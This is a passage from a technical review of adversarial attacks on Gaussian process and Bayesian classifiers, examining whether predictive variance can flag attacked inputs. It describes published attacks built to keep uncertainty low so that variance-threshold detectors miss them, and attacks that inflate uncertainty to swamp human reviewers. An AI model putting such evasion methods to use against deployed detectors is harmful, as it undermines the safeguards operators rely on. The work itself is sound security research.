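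More recently, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed gradient-based attacks designed either to shift a particular point prediction or to alter the entire predictive distribution, including its uncertainty. The second kind of attack directly challenges any defence that relies on the variance being reliable at the perturbed input.

### Where the argument goes through

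High variance does rule out a confident prediction under many GP models. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the formula for the posterior mean gives

|m(x)| ≤ √( k(x, x) − v(x) ) × √( **y**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**y** )

The closer v(x) is to its prior value, the closer the mean must be to zero. With prior variance 1 and a label factor of 5, a probit classifier can't give either class a probability of 0.9 where v(x) is above 0.88. (In a classifier, values fitted by the approximation replace the labels.)

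Far from the data, the variance is certain to be high if the kernel decays with distance. For the squared-exponential kernel, if every training input is at least D from x, then

v(x) ≥ a² − n a⁴ exp(−D²/ℓ²) / σ²

Suppose a GP regression has 1,000 labels of ±1, a = 1 and noise variance 0.1. At a point five lengthscales from every training input, the predictive variance is within 0.0000002 of the prior variance, and the predictive mean is at most 0.04 in magnitude. Gal and Smith's first kind of adversarial example, a confidently classified input far from the data, therefore can't occur there.

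A linear kernel gives no such protection. Along a ray from the origin, the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance. If the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.25 at distance 1, the probit probability there is 0.81. As distance increases, the probability approaches 0.977 even though the variance grows without limit.

With a squared-exponential kernel and a = 1, no perturbation shorter than 2.56ℓ/‖m‖ can turn one confident classification into the opposite one. For ℓ = 3, this radius is 1.54 when ‖m‖ = 5 but only 0.077 when ‖m‖ = 100.

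The variance itself can expose a small perturbation only if the lengthscale is long compared with the distance from a valid input to its nearest training inputs, and short compared with the distance an attacker must move the input to cause an error. With one or two input dimensions and well-separated classes, a lengthscale can satisfy both conditions given enough data. On the 500-dimensional spheres, the first distance is about 1.3 and the second 0.3, so no lengthscale can satisfy both unless the kernel includes the symmetry.

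## Experiments on variance as a detector of adversarial inputs

The simplest defence based on uncertainty is to reject any input whose predictive variance is above a threshold, or pass it to a person. Most attacks only try to change the predicted class, often with the smallest change to the input that works, but an attacker who knows about the threshold can also search for an input whose variance stays below it. The first experiments with GPs, in 2017, tested only attackers who ignored the threshold.

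### Gaussian processes on top of deep networks

GPs with standard kernels do poorly on images, so Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, combined them with neural networks. In their model, a convolutional network turns each image into a short list of numbers, which a GP classifier with a squared-exponential kernel takes as input. They trained both parts together and compared the hybrid with ordinary networks.

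Their first attack was the one-step FGSM. As the step size increased on MNIST, the hybrid's error rose much more slowly than the ordinary network's. They also tested the hybrid on the images that FGSM had produced for the ordinary network. For large steps, the hybrid's class probabilities came close to uniform, which indicates high uncertainty.

The hybrid made more errors on these images, which were made to attack a different model, than on images made with its own gradients. An attack with full access to a model should work at least as well as one aimed at a different model, so the hybrid's own gradients were probably a poor guide for constructing attacks. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest this is because, with a squared-exponential kernel, the step that lowers the probability of the right class fastest may lead away from all the data without reaching the region of another class.

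The second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches step by step for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean (L2) distance, that changes the predicted class. It always succeeded against the ordinary networks but failed against the hybrid on 381 of 1,000 MNIST images and 207 of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Where it succeeded against the hybrid on MNIST, the perturbation it found was on average 0.53 larger than for the ordinary network, measured on pixel values between −1 and 1.

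Some of the attack's failures may come from how the hybrid computes its probabilities. It gives 0.999 to the class with the highest latent score and splits the remaining 0.001 among the other nine. If one score is almost certainly the highest, the log ratio between the top class and any other stays at 9.1 when the image changes slightly, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Bradshaw and colleagues used the attack's default settings and warn that tuning might make it more effective.

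The successful L2 attacks are weak evidence for the hybrid's uncertainty. The hybrid was unsure on these MNIST images, typically giving the true class a probability of 0.44, but the ordinary network was also unsure, giving it 0.49 on the images that fooled it. The attack stops just past the decision boundary, where any classifier gives the top two classes nearly equal probability.

The hybrid's uncertainty was more useful on unfamiliar data. When Bradshaw and colleagues tested the MNIST models on photographs of house numbers, the average log probability of the true digit was −2.15 for the hybrid and −4.69 for the ordinary network. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits would give −2.30. The hybrid classified slightly fewer images correctly (27.6% against 30.4%) but was much less confident when it was wrong.

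In such a hybrid, the GP measures distance between the network's outputs, not between images. If a tiny change to an image makes the network's output match that of a typical image of another class, the GP's variance is low because that output is close to its training data.

### Rejecting inputs outside the normal range

In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) directly tested rejection on GP classifiers without a neural network. The four tasks were detecting junk mail, detecting malicious PDF files, and distinguishing two pairs of MNIST digits, 1 from 9 and 3 from 8. They computed the range that covers 95% of the variances for unmodified test inputs and rejected every input outside it. They did the same with the latent mean.

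The table gives the percentage of inputs that this rule rejected. The three middle columns are for an FGSM-style attack that changes every feature by the given step and targets the GP itself. The last column is for the L2 attack, which targets a neural network that imitated a related GP model.

| Task | Unmodified | Step 0.01 | Step 0.1 | Step 0.4 | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk mail | 8.1 | 3.6 | 44.6 | 100 | 0 |
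| MNIST 1 or 9 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 100 | 0 |
| MNIST 3 or 8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PDF malware | 11.0 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | not tested |

According to the abstract, even unoptimised thresholds reject adversarial examples "in many scenarios", but the evaluation describes the rule as quite successful only on spam (except against Carlini and Wagner's attacks), mixed on 1 against 9, and poor on the other two tasks. On malware, the rule rejected a smaller share of the attacked files than of the unmodified ones for every attack tested.

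Even the rule's successes depend on the attacker taking a larger step than necessary. On 1 against 9, steps of 0.2 and 0.4 both reduce the classifier's accuracy to 51.0%, but the rule rejects only 32% of images at 0.2 and all of them at 0.4. On junk mail, accuracy is about 35% at steps of both 0.1 and 0.2, while the rejection rate rises from 44.6% to 100%.

The L2 attack lowered the classifier's accuracy to 53.2% on 3 against 8, 56.6% on 1 against 9 and 62.2% on junk mail, and the rule rejected none of these inputs. Although the attack did not target the variance, it kept the Euclidean change small, and a small Euclidean change can't raise the variance much under a squared-exponential kernel. Grosse and colleagues suspected such a link because their kernel also uses Euclidean distance, and they suggested trying kernels based on other distances.

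Many of these L2 inputs should have looked suspicious because their latent means were close to zero. On 1 against 9, the latent mean had an average magnitude of 3.49 for unmodified images and 0.18 for the L2 attack. A latent mean of 0.18 gives a probit class probability of at most 0.57, so the classifier was close to guessing. The rule probably missed this because it used a single range for both classes. One class has positive latent means and the other has negative ones, so zero falls in the middle of that range and the least certain predictions look the most normal. A rule that also rejected latent means near zero would have caught many of these inputs.

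The failure on 3 against 8 is due more to the fitted model than to variance in general. For unmodified test images, the latent means had an average magnitude of about 0.00000001. (One caption labels these figures as variances, but the text identifies them as means.) The classifier was still right 94.4% of the time, because the predicted class depends only on the sign of the mean, but every class probability was practically one half. Under a squared-exponential kernel, means this small occur when test images are about six lengthscales from the nearest training images. The variance is then at its prior value for nearly every image, so no threshold can separate attacked images from unmodified ones.

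Something similar probably happened with the malware. After a step of 0.4, the latent mean was zero to 40 decimal places, so these inputs were extremely far from the training data and their variance must have been at its maximum. The rule rejected none of them. If more than a few per cent of unmodified files also have the maximum variance, the normal range extends up to that maximum, and no input's variance can exceed it. Few of these large steps caused misclassifications, but a subtler attack that changes one feature at a time lowered the classifier's accuracy to 67.5%, again with no rejections.

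The range can't have been an exact 95% range either. Two such tests together would reject between 5% and 10% of the data used to set them, and the rates of 0.4% and 11.0% lie outside these limits. The rule was far stricter on some tasks than on others, so their rejection rates are hard to compare.

Grosse and colleagues presented the rule as a first step and left the study of attackers who adapt to it for later work, then built such an attacker.

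### Attacks that keep the uncertainty low

In 2018, Grosse and colleagues included the defence as a constraint in the attacker's optimisation problem. Their attack looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier choose the wrong class with a confidence above 0.95, while its uncertainty, measured by a variance, is no higher than it was for the original input.

The second condition defeats every defence that rejects inputs only when their variance exceeds a threshold, because any threshold that accepts the original input also accepts the changed version. The condition on confidence fixes the weakness of the earlier L2 attack, whose adversarial examples lay so close to the decision boundary that the classifier's low confidence could have exposed them.

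The experiments used GP classifiers trained on 750 examples for each of five two-class tasks: spam detection, two pairs of MNIST digits, and two pairs of items from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothes and shoes. The attack succeeded on every input tested, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948.

To find out how much harder the second condition makes the attack, they also ran it without that condition. The table gives the average size of the change per feature.

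| Task | Confidence only | Confidence and low uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Junk mail | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| MNIST 1 or 9 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| MNIST 3 or 8 | 0.029 | 0.030 |

On the two MNIST tasks, keeping the uncertainty low made the attack practically no harder. This fits the bounds in the previous section, which allow a small step to change the latent mean far more than the variance. On Fashion-MNIST, the average change was 0.019 for sandals against sneakers but 0.194 for trousers against ankle boots, which is large enough to see in a picture. A 100% success rate there means less than on spam, because the attack had no limit on the size of the change.

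Grosse and colleagues also tested the changed, low-uncertainty inputs on a GP classifier trained on different examples, an ordinary neural network and a Bayesian neural network, and accuracy dropped clearly in all three. The Bayesian network was generally uncertain about the images it got wrong when they came from L2 attacks made for an ordinary network, which were used for comparison. But it was confident about many of the low-uncertainty inputs that it misclassified and unsure about some that it classified correctly. A threshold on uncertainty would therefore have rejected some of the right answers and kept many of the wrong ones. The paper presents this result as histograms and doesn't give a detection rate for any particular threshold.

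They conclude from this that uncertainty measures "cannot be used as a defense". That seems right for the GP classifiers they trained, but 750 examples is very little for images. With more data, the variance at ordinary inputs would be lower, so an unusual input might stand out more. The 2017 rule also rejected inputs with unusually low variance, and the new attack often lowered the variance below that of the original input. A two-sided rule like this might have caught some of these inputs, until the attacker also set a lower limit on the variance.

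### How far the variance can rise near an image

Cardelli and colleagues approached the problem from the model's side. They calculated the highest variance anywhere in T and divided it by the variance at the test point:

ratio = max over x in T of v(x) / v(x\*)

If this ratio is close to 1, the model is not much more uncertain at any input in T than at the original, so a variance threshold cannot tell them apart. The experiments used the images and the type of neural-network kernel from the MNIST patch experiment, and let the pixels of one patch in each image change by up to 0.15. The kernel's depth ranged from 1 to 10 layers, and the training set from 100 to 2,000 images.

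The ratio rose steadily with the number of training images. With a fixed kernel, more data can't raise the variance anywhere, so the ratio can rise only if the variance at x\* falls faster than the maximum in T. This makes sense, since new training images are ordinary digits and reduce uncertainty about other ordinary digits more than about digits with a distorted patch.

The ratio fell quickly as layers were added, then levelled off. The kernel's formula suggests why. Without a bias term, as in Cardelli and colleagues' main model, two images with a correlation of 0.5 before the first layer have a correlation of 0.90 after ten layers, and a correlation of 0.9 rises to 0.96. The uncorrelated part for the first pair is five times as large as for the second before the first layer (0.5 against 0.1), but only 2.3 times as large after ten. A deep kernel of this kind therefore distinguishes less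 between close and distant training images, and the variance depends less on where the input lies. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that this could explain the mixed results of defences based on variance.

Three images with one patch each are too few to establish either trend in general. Cardelli and colleagues also found that the less robust patches had higher ratios, and took this as evidence of a link between adversarial examples and uncertainty. But a larger patch raises both the ratio and their bound on the failure probability, so patch size alone could produce this pattern.

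A variance threshold can fail even when the ratio is high, because the attacker can avoid the most uncertain input in T. Take the earlier GP with lengthscale 3 and exact readings of −5 and 5, and add a second input coordinate, so that the readings are at (0, 0) and (1, 0). Let x\* be (0.35, 0), and let T extend 0.3 to either side of it in both coordinates. The highest variance in T is 32 times the variance at x\*, but the variance rises this much only when the second coordinate changes. If the attacker changes only the first coordinate, moving to (0.65, 0), the predicted class changes, as it did in one dimension, and the variance is the same as at x\*.

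### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

More recent work includes attacks on the uncertainty estimate itself, even when the predicted class stays the same. An attacker can raise the uncertainty of ordinary inputs to overwhelm the people who review doubtful cases, or lower the uncertainty of strange inputs so that nobody reviews them. Arce and colleagues' attacks on Bayesian predictive distributions, mentioned earlier, are an example.

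Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, published online in October 2025, measured how far an attacker can raise or lower a model's uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of a single deep network's class probabilities, and did not use GPs or posterior variances. This entropy is high when the network gives several classes similar probabilities, but it can be low for an input unlike anything in the training data. They tested 23 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training.

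For each image, they ran one attack to lower the entropy and one to raise it, and called the difference the uncertainty span. On CIFAR-10, with each colour value changing by at most 8 steps out of 255, the average span was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the 15 models, where the highest possible entropy is 2.30. They consider the 15th model's result, 0.15, unreliable because its gradients are known to mislead attacks like theirs. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 steps, the spans were between 1.35 and 2.27, out of a possible 6.91.

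Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects the uncertainty as well as the prediction. They reason that it makes the decision boundary, where entropy is high, harder to reach. It also makes models less confident from the start, so an attacker has to change their output more to make them confident. However, all 23 classifiers were adversarially trained, so there was no ordinary classifier to compare them with. The only direct comparison is between two networks that label every pixel of a photograph. The span was 2.64 for the ordinary network and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one, out of about 3.04, but the two also differed in design.

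A small span can also come from a model that has low confidence on every input. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable span classified 86% of images correctly, but its average confidence was about 39 percentage points below its accuracy. Such estimates give users little information, even though an attacker can't change them much.

They also tested whether entropy could still pick out images from classes absent from the networks' training data. They scored this by the probability that an unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For five of six CIFAR-10 models, an attack on the unfamiliar images lowered the score from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so after the attack this model's predictions were usually more certain for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

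If a GP's kernel is known, we can bound how much such attacks change the standard deviation. As the previous section showed, under a squared-exponential kernel with a = 1 and ℓ = 3, moving the input by 0.3 changes the standard deviation by at most 0.1. A user who wants to catch every input whose standard deviation was above 0.5 before an attack of this size can set the threshold at 0.4, though this causes more false alarms. In regression with a fixed kernel, the attacker can lower the variance without knowing the labels, because the variance formula doesn't include them.

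This margin stops an attacker from passing off an unfamiliar input as a familiar one, but not from pushing a familiar input into the wrong class, as at (0.65, 0) in the last example.

### Testing a threshold against the worst input

A threshold protects a test point if every input in T that changes the predicted class has a variance above the threshold. The defence therefore depends on the lowest variance among these inputs. Attacks like the one from 2018 can show that this variance is too low, but a failed attack doesn't prove that all of these inputs are above the threshold.

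The branch-and-bound method of Patanè and colleagues could answer this question for a two-class GP because it already bounds both m(x) and v(x) over a box. One would split T into boxes and discard every box where the latent mean keeps its sign or the lower limit on the variance is above the threshold. If no boxes remain, no input in T can change the class without its variance exceeding the threshold. Like the original method, this would be far too slow for whole images.

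In the two-reading example, every threshold that accepts x\* fails this test. A threshold can pass when the classes are far apart. Suppose a GP with one input and a = ℓ = 1 has exact readings of 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 4, and the attacker may move the input by up to 2.5 from x\* = 0. The mean changes sign at x = 2, and the variance is at least 0.89 between 2 and 2.5, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects every input that changes the class. If the second reading is at x = 1 instead, the mean changes sign at x = 0.5, where the variance is 0.030, and the same threshold accepts inputs that change the class.
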